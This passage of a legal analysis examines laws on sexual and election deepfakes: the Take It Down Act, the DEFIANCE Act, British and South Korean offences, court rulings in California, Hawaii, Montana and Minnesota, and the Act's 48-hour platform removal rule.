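This part of the Act applies only once a forgery is published. It would not have applied to the Lancaster boys if they had made 350 pictures and kept them on a laptop, nor would it apply to a man who did the same with pictures of his colleagues. Asking someone else to make a forgery, keeping one and looking at one are not offences under the Act. Showing a picture around a locker room on a phone is probably not an offence either, since the defendant has to use an online service. Courts will have to decide whether sending a message to a single friend counts as publishing.

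The Act also gives the victim no right to sue the publisher. Its 48-hour removal rule may get the picture taken down, but punishment depends on a federal prosecutor choosing to bring a case. In the first three successful prosecutions involving manipulated images, each defendant had targeted several women, according to Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026), which summarises a report by the newsletter Court Watch.

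### The DEFIANCE Act

A U.S. Senate bill, the *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, would extend the 2022 law to forgeries and let the victim sue. Ruiz could sue anyone who knowingly disclosed the naked picture, made or kept it intending to disclose it, or asked for it and received it. In each case she would have to show that she had not consented and that the defendant knew this or recklessly disregarded it.

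Under the bill, she could also sue someone who only made the picture, if he knew or recklessly disregarded that making it had harmed her or was reasonably likely to. This is a compromise between the two sides of the argument over private deepfakes. Kirkpatrick thinks the maker wrongs his subject even if she never finds out, but the bill requires actual or likely harm, and a forgery that nobody discovers will not lead to a lawsuit.

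The bill addresses several of the problems Megan Pete faced in Miami. A picture can still meet the bill's definition if it carries a label or disclaimer. Ruiz could recover $150,000 without proving any loss, or $250,000 if the conduct was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. She could instead choose her actual damages plus the defendant's profits, and the court could add punitive damages, lawyers' fees and an order to delete the picture. She could ask to sue under a pseudonym to avoid linking her name to the image in a public record. She would have ten years to sue from discovering the violation, or from turning 18 if that came later.

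The bill would not help Ruiz identify an anonymous uploader, and a 19-year-old defendant might still be unable to pay damages. It would also do little against websites. Because it leaves intellectual property law as it is, Ruiz could hardly use the intellectual property exception to Section 230, which she could use under the NO FAKES Act.

The Senate passed the bill on 13 January 2026, but the House had not voted on it by late November. *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, went back to the Capitol on 17 November to ask for a vote. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who is campaigning for the bill, blames the delay on her name being on it, according to *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress* (DeFrank, 2026). If the House does not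 pass it before this Congress ends, supporters will have to start again.

### Making, requesting and viewing: Britain and South Korea

England and Wales punish making a sexual forgery as well as sharing one. Sharing has been a specific offence since January 2024, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added two more offences, which took effect in February 2026. One is intentionally creating a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent or a reasonable belief in consent. The other is requesting such an image, even if nobody makes it. The prosecutor does not have to prove a motive, any harm or a plan to share the image. The definition of an intimate image is wider than the American one, since it includes people in underwear or see-through clothes. The maximum sentence is lower, at six months, and a defendant who proves a reasonable excuse is not guilty.

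British law therefore comes close to Kirkpatrick's position. The man with the secret folder commits an offence when he makes the first picture, although the police will rarely find out unless they search his computer for some other reason.

South Korea goes further still. In 2024, after reports of Telegram chat rooms in which members traded fake nudes of classmates, teachers and soldiers, its National Assembly made it a crime to possess, buy, store or view a sexual forgery, punishable by up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000. The Assembly also removed the requirement that the maker intend to distribute the forgery, and raised the maximum sentence for making or distributing one from five years to seven. Legislators deleted the word "knowingly" from the viewing offence just before the vote because they feared suspects would use it as an excuse, though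 Korean criminal law generally requires intent.

The argument for punishing people who view sexual forgeries in a chat room is that the pictures are made for them. Neither the American crime nor the British offences cover a member who never posts or requests anything. But a ban on viewing would require the police to examine people's phones, and it would put at risk someone who opened a link without knowing what it was. In the United States, it would also face a constitutional obstacle that a ban on publication does not.

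### How state courts upheld laws on real images

No appeals court appears to have ruled yet on whether the federal crime is constitutional. The best guide is state court decisions on "revenge porn" laws, which punish people for sharing real intimate images without consent.

In Vermont, a woman sent naked pictures of herself to a man over Facebook Messenger. Rebekah VanBuren, who described herself as his girlfriend, found them in his account, posted them publicly and tagged the woman, according to the opinion in *Vermont v. VanBuren* (Justia). When asked to take them down, VanBuren said she would ruin the woman. The trial judge dismissed the charge, holding that the law failed strict scrutiny because the state had not shown why civil penalties would not be enough.

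In *State v. VanBuren*, a majority of the Vermont Supreme Court upheld the state's law against sharing sexual images of people without their consent. The court rejected the state's arguments that such images are obscene or belong to a new category of unprotected speech. It reasoned that obscenity law protects unwilling viewers, while this law protects the person in the picture, and that only the US Supreme Court should add new categories. It then held that the law survived strict scrutiny because the speech was purely private and of little constitutional value, the harm was severe, and the law was narrow. The law applied only to defined kinds of images, required an intent to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce, and exempted matters of public concern. The court did not accept that civil penalties always restrict speech less than criminal ones, since a large damages award can deter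 speakers too.

Justice Marilyn Skoglund dissented because she did not think the state could override free speech by "protecting people from their own folly", Courthouse News reported. In a later ruling, partly reproduced on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the court upheld the law but dismissed the charge against VanBuren. The woman had not been in a relationship with the man when she sent him the pictures, and the state had no evidence that he had promised to keep them private, so it could not prove that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy.

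Illinois took another route in *People v. Austin* (2019). Bethany Austin found naked pictures that a neighbour had sent to her fiancé. After the engagement ended and he blamed her for it, she sent the pictures to his family with a letter giving her side. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the state's law by five votes to two, although the law required no intent to harm. The majority applied only intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. It chose this standard because the law depended on consent and privacy, not on what the picture showed, and because it concerned purely private matters.

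Two later courts applied the stricter test and still upheld the laws. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the state's law in the case of a man who had used his former girlfriend's passwords to find sexual images of her and then spread them. In *State v. Katz* (2022), the Indiana Supreme Court upheld its state's law in the case of a man who had secretly filmed his girlfriend during sex and sent the video to another woman. Neither law required an intent to harm, which supports the constitutionality of the Take It Down Act, under which actual harm is enough even without that intent.

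*When Free Speech and Privacy Collide*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, argues that other courts should follow *Austin* because strict scrutiny carries such a strong presumption against a law. The weak point of *Austin* is its claim that the Illinois law did not depend on content. A law that covers naked pictures but not holiday pictures plainly depends on content, and the US Supreme Court has been strict about such laws since *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015). Supporters of a law on forgeries would do better to prepare for strict scrutiny.

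### Whether the reasoning covers fabricated images

Some of the case for punishing the sharing of real intimate images is even stronger for forgeries. Skoglund's remark about folly does not apply to a girl who posted a school photograph. Forgery cases also avoid the problem that defeated VanBuren's prosecution, because a victim who never took or sent a naked picture does not have to show that she expected it to stay private. Under the federal crime, prosecutors must prove lack of consent for forgeries instead of the expectation of privacy they must prove for real images.

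But the Vermont court relied heavily on the long history of American privacy law, in particular the tort of publicising true facts about someone's private life, and a forgery reveals no such facts. Defamation and false light, the older claims that deal with falsehood, require that somebody could believe the falsehood, and *Alvarez* protects many plain lies. A challenger could therefore argue that a ban on openly fake pictures punishes speech merely because it is hurtful, which *Falwell* forbids when the speech is about public figures.

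The Vermont court was concerned with harm to the person pictured, and a convincing fake can harm her in much the same way. In *Alvarez* the justices thought the truth was a good enough remedy for a lie about medals. It is a poor remedy here, since respondents in Kugler and Pace's survey thought a pornographic deepfake was no less wrong when it was labeled as fake.

Judges have also dealt with fabricated sexual images of real people in cases about "morphed" pictures, which put a real child's face on an adult's body. When the Supreme Court struck down a ban on wholly computer-made child pornography in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it left morphed pictures out of its ruling because they affect real children. Federal appeals courts have since disagreed about them, though most treat them as unprotected by the First Amendment. Midpage's *United States v. Clifford Mecham* lists the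 main cases. The Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota and six other states, held in *United States v. Anderson* (2014) that a picture is protected if no child was abused in making it. But it upheld the conviction because the harm to the girl whose face the defendant had used was enough to satisfy strict scrutiny.

*Anderson* is probably the most useful precedent for the Take It Down Act. The picture was fake and the court applied strict scrutiny, but the government still won because the image harmed an identifiable person. However, the victim was a minor, and courts let the state restrict more speech to protect children. A prosecution over a forgery of a private adult should still succeed. The outcome is less certain for a forgery of a politician, because the state court decisions relied on the speech being private, and a court would first have to agree that a politician's naked body is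 a private matter.

Laws against making or keeping a forgery are on weaker ground. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) the Supreme Court held that the state may not punish a man for having obscene films in his own home. The Seventh Circuit applied that rule in August 2026 to Steven Anderegg, whom prosecutors accuse of generating sexual images of children with Stable Diffusion. The judges had misgivings, but they upheld the dismissal of the possession charge, because in *Free Speech Coalition* the Supreme Court had already rejected the government's reasons for an exception, according to the opinion in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). The government conceded that the images showed no actual child. The charges of producing and distributing the images remain. (In Ohio, a trial judge rejected a First Amendment challenge to charges of receiving and possessing such material, as the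 Justice Department's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses* reports.)

Unlike Anderegg's images, a sexual forgery has a real victim, and the Supreme Court does allow states to protect real children by banning possession of sexual images of them. Supporters of a rule like South Korea's could argue that the same reasoning applies to adults, but no Supreme Court decision has extended it that far. A British-style ban on making a forgery, even without sharing it, falls somewhere in between. The DEFIANCE Act's production claim requires harm or likely harm, which the British offence does not, and this would give a court a reason to uphold it.

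### The civil-liberties objections

Most civil-liberties criticism of the Take It Down Act concerns the removal rule. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship" while accepting that sharing intimate images without consent does serious, gendered harm. Critics raise narrower objections to the crime itself. Terms such as "public concern" are undefined, so cautious satirists may avoid even lawful work, and prosecutors may choose cases for political reasons. Supporters can reply that the conditions about realism, consent and public concern exclude nearly all satire, and that prosecutors must prove each of them beyond reasonable doubt, though these safeguards protect people better against conviction than against investigation.

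Another worry is that many offenders are schoolchildren, for whom a federal felony seems a severe punishment. Federal law generally leaves the prosecution of juveniles to the states, so the Act will mostly apply to adults. The state laws that do apply to teenagers can be harsher, as in the Lancaster case, which involved 59 felony counts.

Some critics distinguish well-drafted laws from badly drafted ones. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, a campaign page from a digital-rights group, supports that bill because its terms are specific enough to leave other speech alone. Mike Masnick, in a post collected in Masnick and Moody's *nudification* on Techdirt, accepts that the government has a legitimate interest in stopping nudification without consent. He criticizes Minnesota's 2026 law on nudification services because, unlike the federal crime, it applies even when the person agreed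 and includes the inner thigh in its list of intimate parts.

The main constitutional fight of 2026 is also over Minnesota's law, which Elon Musk's side is challenging before the Eighth Circuit (Kosseff, 2026, *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*). The case is about the liability of companies rather than of the people who publish forgeries. But the same court decided *Anderson*, and what it writes in this case about fake nudes of adults will probably be cited in the first serious challenge to the federal crime.

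## Election deepfake statutes and what courts have done with them

Unlike a sexual forgery, a fake meant to swing an election usually has to deceive people, but only until they have voted. Suppose Dana Ruiz, the imaginary councillor, is up for re-election on a Tuesday. On the Saturday before, an anonymous account posts a recording in which her voice offers a builder a planning permit for cash. She denies it at once, but a guilty politician would deny it too. Reporters need a day or two to find an audio expert, and by then many people have voted. Ruiz has a strong defamation claim, but a court might take a year or more to decide it and would not order a new election.

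Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023, a recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. Slovak law restricts campaigning and coverage in the 48 hours before a vote, which made the recording harder to answer. Šimečka's party had led in some polls and came second. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik, who studied the case in 2024, warned against attributing the result to the recording.

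Supporters of election deepfake statutes want a remedy that works within days, such as a quick court order, and a penalty that deters people from posting fakes. They also point out that the voters a fake deceives have no claim in tort.

### The parts of a typical statute

Texas and California passed the first election deepfake laws in 2019. By the end of 2025, the advocacy group Public Citizen counted 28 states with such laws, some of which courts had already blocked. There is no federal equivalent. The Federal Election Commission decided in 2024 not to write rules for AI and said that its existing ban on fraudulently posing as another campaign applies whatever technology is used. Matthew Shapanka, a lawyer at Covington, writes in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that no consensus has emerged among the state laws.

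Montana's SB 25, *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications* (Montana Legislature, 2025), has all the usual parts of an election deepfake statute. It defines a deepfake as AI-generated or digitally manipulated content that depicts a candidate or party, with intent to injure their reputation "or otherwise deceive a voter". The content must also appear to a reasonable person to show something that did not happen, or give a fundamentally different impression from the original recording. The Act bans people "working in an official election capacity", a phrase it leaves undefined, from paying for or sponsoring an election message that they know or should know is a deepfake.

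The ban applies within 60 days of the start of voting. It is unclear whether the ban continues after early voting begins, when a fake is hardest to rebut. A sponsor can avoid liability by adding a notice that AI has significantly edited the content and that it "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". Satire, news coverage and online services that carry other people's posts are exempt.

A candidate or the candidate's party may sue, and the judge must hear the case ahead of others if the harm is continuing. The plaintiff does not have to prove any loss but must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Anyone can also complain to the state's commissioner of political practices, who enforces campaign law. A first violation brings a civil penalty, a second can lead to six months in jail, and a third is a felony with up to two years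 in prison.

Montana's law is narrower in several respects than the two others that federal judges have rejected on free-speech grounds.

| | California AB 2839 | Hawaii Act 191 | Montana SB 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 120 days before an election | February to the November election, in even years | Within 60 days of the start of voting |
| State of mind | Knew the content was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was | Reckless about the risk of harming a candidate or changing votes | Knew or should have known it was a deepfake |
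| Satire | Allowed with a label | No exemption | Exempt |
| Size of a label on video | As large as the largest text | As large as the largest text | At least 4 percent of the picture's height |
| Who may sue | Officials, candidates and anyone who receives the content | Officials, the person shown, candidates likely to be injured, groups representing voters | The candidate or the candidate's party |
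| Criminal penalty | None | Petty misdemeanor, or a felony if the aim is violence | From the second violation |

### California: one law falls to Section 230, another to free speech

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris. An AI-generated copy of her voice called her the ultimate diversity hire. Kohls labelled the video parody. Governor Gavin Newsom denounced it and signed two bills on election deepfakes on 17 September. Kohls sued within minutes, according to his lawyers' account in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). The social network X and the satirical news site The Babylon Bee later brought their own challenges.

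California's AB 2655 would have required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). On 5 August 2025 Judge John Mendez struck it down because it conflicted with Section 230. He did not decide whether it also violated the First Amendment, The Washington Stand reported. This reasoning leaves Congress free to impose a similar duty because Congress, unlike a state, can make exceptions to Section 230.

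The second law, AB 2839, targeted people who distribute election deepfakes. Mendez struck it down on 29 August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta*, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, after provisionally blocking it in October 2024. The law covered fakes likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, or to undermine confidence in an election's outcome, but not fakes likely to help a candidate or increase that confidence. For example, it would have allowed a fake video of Harris rescuing a drowning child but not one of her pushing him in. Courts call this viewpoint discrimination and almost never allow it.

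California replied that the law covered only content that passes for an authentic record, so it did not threaten satire. But the state had earlier told Judge Mendez that a voter could have thought the Harris video was real. The exemption for satire also required a label, and Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer on parody "would kill the joke". The label's text had to be as large as the largest text in the video, so in many cases it would have filled the screen.

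He also objected that AB 2839 let too many people sue. Any recipient of the content could bring a claim, even against someone who had only reposted it, whereas defamation law gives the claim to the person whose reputation suffered. Campaigns and their supporters could have used the law to sue critics in the middle of an election.

California appealed on 19 September 2025, and the two sides filed their main briefs in January and March 2026. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled yet. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the challengers' brief defends the ruling on AB 2655. The appeal may therefore not address the free-speech ruling on AB 2839, which raises the question that matters more to other states.

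### Hawaii and strict scrutiny, step by step

On 30 January 2026, three days before Hawaii's Act 191 was due to apply again, Judge Shanlyn Park permanently barred the state from enforcing it. The plaintiffs were The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, who has about 7,500 followers on Facebook and wanted to oppose the re-election of Governor Josh Green, a Democrat. O'Brien planned to post AI-generated pictures of Donald Trump endorsing Green and of Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels", but held back because she feared prosecution. The state's lawyers argued that the Act did not cover her pictures, but they never promised not to prosecute her, so Park let the case proceed.

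The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) shows how a court applies strict scrutiny. The court first asked whether the Act restricted speech because of its content. The Act covered only "advertisements", defined as any communication that identifies a candidate or ballot question and takes a side, so it prohibited a fake about a governor but not one about a film star. The state conceded that the Act regulated speech by subject. The Act also treated speakers differently by exempting broadcasters and most online services.

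She then asked whether Act 191 covered only speech that the First Amendment does not fully protect, such as defamation or fraud. Those categories usually require actual harm, but the Act required only reckless disregard of a risk of harming a candidate or changing how people vote. Most political advertising is meant to change how people vote. Strict scrutiny therefore applied, and the state had to justify the law.

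Park accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest and that deepfakes may threaten it, although the legislature had apparently not considered any example of a deepfake that affected an election. She relied instead on the state's experts, who cited research suggesting that fakes can confuse voters, reduce trust in news and lead people to dismiss real evidence. She found no support in the record for the legislature's claim that deepfakes lead to election violence.

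The Act failed on the last question, whether the state could protect elections while restricting less speech. Park considered three alternatives.

- The state or anyone else could answer a fake with accurate information. One of the state's experts said that fakes are too "sticky" and spread too fast for this. The plaintiffs' expert replied that the same is true of written falsehoods and that crowd-sourced fact-checks reduce the spread of misinformation.
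- The state could teach people to recognise fakes. The state's own expert agreed that this would help and objected mainly that it would cost more than a ban. The Supreme Court does not accept cost as a reason to restrict speech.
- The state could enforce existing laws, including defamation law and a Hawaii statute against false information about when, where and how to vote. The state offered no evidence that these were inadequate, and conceded that much of what the Act restricted was already defamation.

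Park also held that the Act was too broad and too vague. It covered anything made with "digital technology", a term it did not define, and the state's lawyers conceded that it could apply to a private message that only one person saw. Speakers had to guess how risky an official would consider their posts. Park thought officials and candidates would probably enforce the Act only against unflattering fakes, since they would have no reason to sue over fakes that helped them.

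The ruling is weakest on the first alternative. Park decided the case without a trial, at a stage where, as she noted, a judge does not weigh conflicting evidence. Yet she found that corrections appeared to be a workable alternative, even though the experts disagreed about whether they work. Hawaii could have put more emphasis on the final weekend, when there is no time for a correction or a course in media literacy. But its Act applied for nine months of every election year, so that argument could justify only a small part of it.

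O'Brien's own pictures show how hard it is to separate satire from false statements of fact. Nobody would think that the governor really held up a sign against unlabelled satire. Some voters would get the joke in the fake endorsement, but others might believe it, and many Democrats would hold it against Green.

### Montana: a narrower law, also blocked

In the spring of 2026, Accountability in State Government, a political committee whose treasurer is the former Republican legislator Dan Bartel, sent out mailers about state legislators' voting records. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), one set criticised candidates' votes by showing them with AI-generated pride flags and preferred-pronoun pins, and another criticised a vote for higher fuel taxes by showing a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out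 of a gas pump. Kiowa County Press reported that the mailers used real photographs and accused candidates of pushing a "woke agenda". Three candidates complained to the commissioner of political practices, who wrote to tell the committee he was investigating. In May, Bartel and the committee sued.

The commissioner, Chris Gallus, did not conclude that the pictures were satire until 20 August, the day before the court hearing and well after the June primary. He announced that he would dismiss all three complaints, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). The satire exemption had worked, but only after the committee had spent four months under investigation. It also left a doubtful case unresolved, since a voter could easily believe that a candidate had worn a pronoun pin, even if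 few would believe in a pump that dispenses cash.

Judge Susan Watters ruled for the plaintiffs on 16 September (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*). According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, she held that the promised dismissals did not end the dispute, and that the law restricts speech by content and viewpoint and is not narrow enough to survive strict scrutiny. The viewpoint problem presumably comes from the definition, which singles out depictions meant to injure a candidate's reputation. Her order is preliminary. It protects only Bartel and his committee, because the Supreme Court limited orders that protect people outside a case in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), so the law still applies to everyone else in Montana.

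State Senator Janet Ellis, the main sponsor of Montana's law, told KTVQ that it doesn't prohibit anything and "just requires disclosure". This is the strongest argument for a statute with a labelling option, since a campaign can still publish its picture. But courts also treat an order to add words as a restriction on speech. They are less strict with the long-standing federal rule that campaign advertisements must name who paid for them. California asked Judge Mendez to treat its labels the same way, but he refused because a label on satire changes a creative work. Montana's law exempts satire, which partly addresses that concern, but it still failed.

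### Minnesota: still in force, but no court has upheld it

Minnesota's statute is in some ways harsher than the others. It criminalises distributing a realistic deepfake of someone without their consent, in a set period before an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result, and labelling the deepfake is not in itself a defence. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, challenged the statute in September 2024, ten days after Kohls sued in California.

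On 9 February 2026 the Eighth Circuit refused to block Minnesota's election deepfake law. It found that Franson had waited too long to ask for an emergency order and that Kohls lacked standing because the law did not threaten him enough for him to sue (Moreno, 2026, *8th Circ. Lets Stand Minn. Law Banning Election Deepfakes*). Franson had waited 16 months, according to *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (Mealey's, 2026). The trial judge, Laura Provinzino, had reasoned that the law did not cover Kohls's videos because he labels them as parody, so reasonable viewers would not take them for real. Kohls had won in California, where the state had said that a voter might believe the Harris video.

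The judges in Minnesota have therefore not decided whether the law violates the First Amendment. X brought a separate challenge in 2025. Provinzino put its constitutional claims on hold until the Eighth Circuit ruled in Kohls's case, as Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) explains. In December 2025 she rejected its Section 230 claim, again for lack of standing. X had not shown that it ever distributes deepfakes in order to influence an election, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*, and its lawyer admitted as much. The free-speech claims can continue, FindLaw reported. (This case is separate from the challenge to Minnesota's 2026 law on nudification services.)

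Minnesota's deepfake law looks unlikely to survive once a judge reaches the free-speech question. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014) the Eighth Circuit struck down an older Minnesota law against knowingly false statements about ballot questions, and two years later the Sixth Circuit struck down Ohio's ban on false statements about candidates. The state's best hope is that judges will treat realistic video as worse than words. Eugene Volokh, a free-speech scholar, told The Washington Times (2024) that some courts may say "it's different when it's a deepfake". To support this argument, Minnesota submitted a statement from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford expert on misinformation. Hancock had used a chatbot to help draft the statement and had not noticed that it cited articles that do not exist, and Judge Provinzino excluded it.

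### Enforcement

The best-known American election deepfake led to a fine and a criminal trial, neither under a deepfake statute. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million because the calls displayed a false caller number, and a telephone company that carried them agreed to pay $1 million.

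New Hampshire charged Kramer with voter suppression, a felony, and with impersonating a candidate. He admitted arranging the calls but said he had wanted to warn people about AI. He also argued that the primary was not a real election because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on all 22 counts.

Opponents of new statutes point out that existing law covered Kramer's fake and that the authorities identified him within weeks. Supporters can reply that the fine came eight months after the vote and that the jury acquitted him. The acquittal does not prove that New Hampshire needed a deepfake law, though, since a jury that accepted Kramer's account of his motives, or of the primary, might have acquitted him under one too. The fake probably made little difference, because Biden won easily as a write-in candidate.

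The Montana complaints are the best-documented use of an election deepfake statute in the 2026 midterms, and nobody was punished. Campaigns meanwhile use the technology openly. In October 2025 the committee that works to elect Republican senators released a video, with a small AI label, in which a computer-generated Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, says "every day gets better for us" about a government shutdown. Schumer had said those words to a news outlet, but never on camera. Whether such a video counts as a deepfake depends on the statute's definition. Montana's might cover it, because viewers see a speech that never took place. Schumer would have trouble proving defamation, because he really said the words.

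### How much fakes have changed elections

Researchers have found little evidence that fakes have changed the result of an election. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed 78 election deepfakes from 2024 for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, using a collection by *WIRED* that covered elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, used AI-generated presenters to avoid government reprisals. For the deceptive half, they estimated that making something similar without AI would have cost a modest amount. They argued that political misinformation depends more on demand for it than on how cheap it is to make.

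The review is dated, because generators have become much better since 2024. It covered only fakes that someone had noticed and reported, and it did not measure how many votes any of them changed. Still, it weakens the claim that AI made the 2024 elections unusually vulnerable, a claim that had motivated many of these statutes.

The experiments on individual viewers support a narrower worry about fakes released just before an election. Hameleers and his team found that a fact-check did not repair a politician's reputation, which undercuts the judges' confidence in corrections. But most of the damage had gone within a week, so a fake released in September should matter much less in November than one released on the last weekend. This favors a law that covers a week or two over Hawaii's nine months. Clark and Lewandowsky found that viewers rely on a fake even after a warning, which also weakens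 the case for the Montana and Hawaii statutes, since both let labelled fakes circulate freely.

### What a narrower law might cover

Mendez suggested some narrower laws. A state could ban false statements about when, where or how to vote, which are easy to check and have little to do with political opinion. He cited Volokh, who thinks such a ban raises fewer constitutional problems, but that lies about campaigns and government officials should be immune from punishment. The Supreme Court wrote in 2018 that it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Such a law would cover a cloned voice of an election official falsely announcing that a polling place had closed. It would not help Ruiz, because the recording of her contains nothing about how to vote.

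Another possibility is to treat the fake as an impersonation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supported California in the AB 2839 case, compared that law to bans on impersonating officials and on misusing someone's likeness, although it conceded that AB 2839 went further. In *Alvarez* the justices described laws against impersonating officials as legitimate. A candidate is not an official, but the comparison fits a cloned voice better than an ordinary campaign lie, because the clone makes the candidate appear to be speaking.

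The election-law scholar Richard Hasen has defended a third approach, which is to require labels on realistic altered video and audio so that voters can tell they are altered. The recent rulings make such a requirement hard to defend in the western states, where the Ninth Circuit applies strict scrutiny even to purely factual disclosures if the speech is not commercial. A requirement for a short line of text on paid advertisements, with satire exempt, would have the best chance of surviving a court challenge.

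Mendez also suggested letting only candidates sue, and only when speech that the First Amendment does not protect has harmed them. A law that combined those limits with the evidence on timing might survive a court challenge. It would apply during the last two weeks of the campaign and any earlier voting, to realistic fakes that the defendant knew were false and meant voters to believe. It would cover flattering fakes as well as damaging ones, which removes the viewpoint problem, and it would exempt satire without requiring a label. A candidate could get a hearing within a day or two, but would have to prove the fake by clear and convincing evidence.

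Even so, a judge might follow Park and hold that defamation law with a faster procedure would serve the same purpose. To avoid that ruling, the state would need to show, with better evidence than Hawaii offered, that a correction cannot work in the last days of a campaign.

Such a law would be most useful against a rival campaign or a political committee, which can be identified and made to pay, and has reason to obey a court order. It would help Ruiz much less. The fake recording came from an anonymous account whose owner she could not identify by Tuesday, and Section 230 generally prevents a state court from ordering the platform to take it down.

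## The case for making platforms remove fabricated images

Dana Ruiz, the imaginary councillor, may never learn who put her face on a naked body, but she knows which website is showing the picture, and the site's staff can delete it in a minute. Supporters of removal duties therefore think the law should direct its pressure at the site. A lawsuit against an anonymous uploader takes months, and convicting him doesn't remove the copies other people have posted. Each day the picture stays online, Ruiz's colleagues and neighbours have another chance to find it.

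Until 2026, American law gave platforms little reason to act on Ruiz's complaint. Section 230 protected them from most lawsuits over users' posts, and no federal statute required them to take down a sexual forgery of an adult. Copyright was the exception, because under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 a service that ignores a proper notice from a copyright owner can lose its protection against an infringement suit. The photographer who took Ruiz's portrait therefore had a better chance of getting the naked version removed than Ruiz did.

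### A test of two complaint forms

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, measured how much difference the law made. They used an image generator to make nude pictures of five fictional women, and checked with face-recognition and reverse-image searches that none of them resembled a real person. They then posted each picture on X from ten new accounts, 50 posts in all. Writing in the women's names, they reported 25 posts through X's form for non-consensual nudity, saying "This is a photo of me," and the other 25 through its copyright form, claiming to own the photo.

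X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright, taking about 20 hours on average and no more than 25. It also temporarily suspended the accounts that posted them. In the three weeks the researchers watched, it removed none of the 25 pictures reported for nudity, although its rules banned sexual deepfakes and called for permanently suspending anyone who originally posted them.

This was a small test of one platform. The pictures all showed young white women and drew about eight views each, so X's moderators may have seen little urgency. But these conditions were the same for both groups, and a result of 25 to 0 is far too lopsided to be chance. Qiwei Li, the lead author, says "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't" in a University of Michigan article, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026).

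A companion study, *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), found less encouraging results for legal pressure. It examined copyright notices about intimate images across many web hosts, and only 4 percent of the reported addresses came down within 48 hours. The sites reported most often for non-commercial images were small. A copyright notice worked within a day on a large American company with a legal department, but notices sent elsewhere usually got no quick response.

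### The 48-hour rule

The Take It Down Act gives the person in the picture a procedure similar to the copyright owner's. This part of the Act, Section 3, took effect on 19 May 2026, a year after the criminal part. The text of the Act, published by the U.S. Congress, applies it to "covered platforms", which are websites, apps and online services that serve the public and either

- primarily provide a forum for content that users make, such as messages, videos, images or games; or
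- publish, host or make available non-consensual intimate images in the regular course of business.

The Act excludes broadband providers, email and sites that mainly show material their operators have chosen, such as a newspaper with a comments section. A site in the second group cannot use that last exclusion. The Act also covers non-profit services. It probably doesn't cover search engines or companies that only rent out servers, though Google accepts removal requests for its search results.

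Ruiz, or someone she authorises, has to send a signed, written request with enough information to find the picture, a way to contact her, and a brief statement that she believes in good faith that it was published without her consent. She doesn't need a police report or proof that the picture is fake. The copyright route that Li and colleagues tested is riskier for a victim, because X passes the complainant's name, email and street address to the person who posted the picture.

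The platform must remove the picture as soon as possible after receiving a valid request, and within 48 hours. In the same period it must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "any known identical copies". The 48 hours start when the request arrives, and Ruiz may not find the picture for weeks. Li and colleagues cite research showing that attention to online content peaks within about 30 hours, so removal will often come too late to stop a picture from going viral. Removal is more useful to a private person who mainly fears that an employer or a classmate will find the picture a year later.

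The removal duty is wider than the crime. The removal section covers an "intimate visual depiction" published without the person's consent, and it omits the crime's conditions about realism, public concern and harm. So a platform that gets a request about a nude picture labelled "AI-generated" should probably remove it, even if publishing it was not a crime. The duty might also cover a satirical nude of a president.

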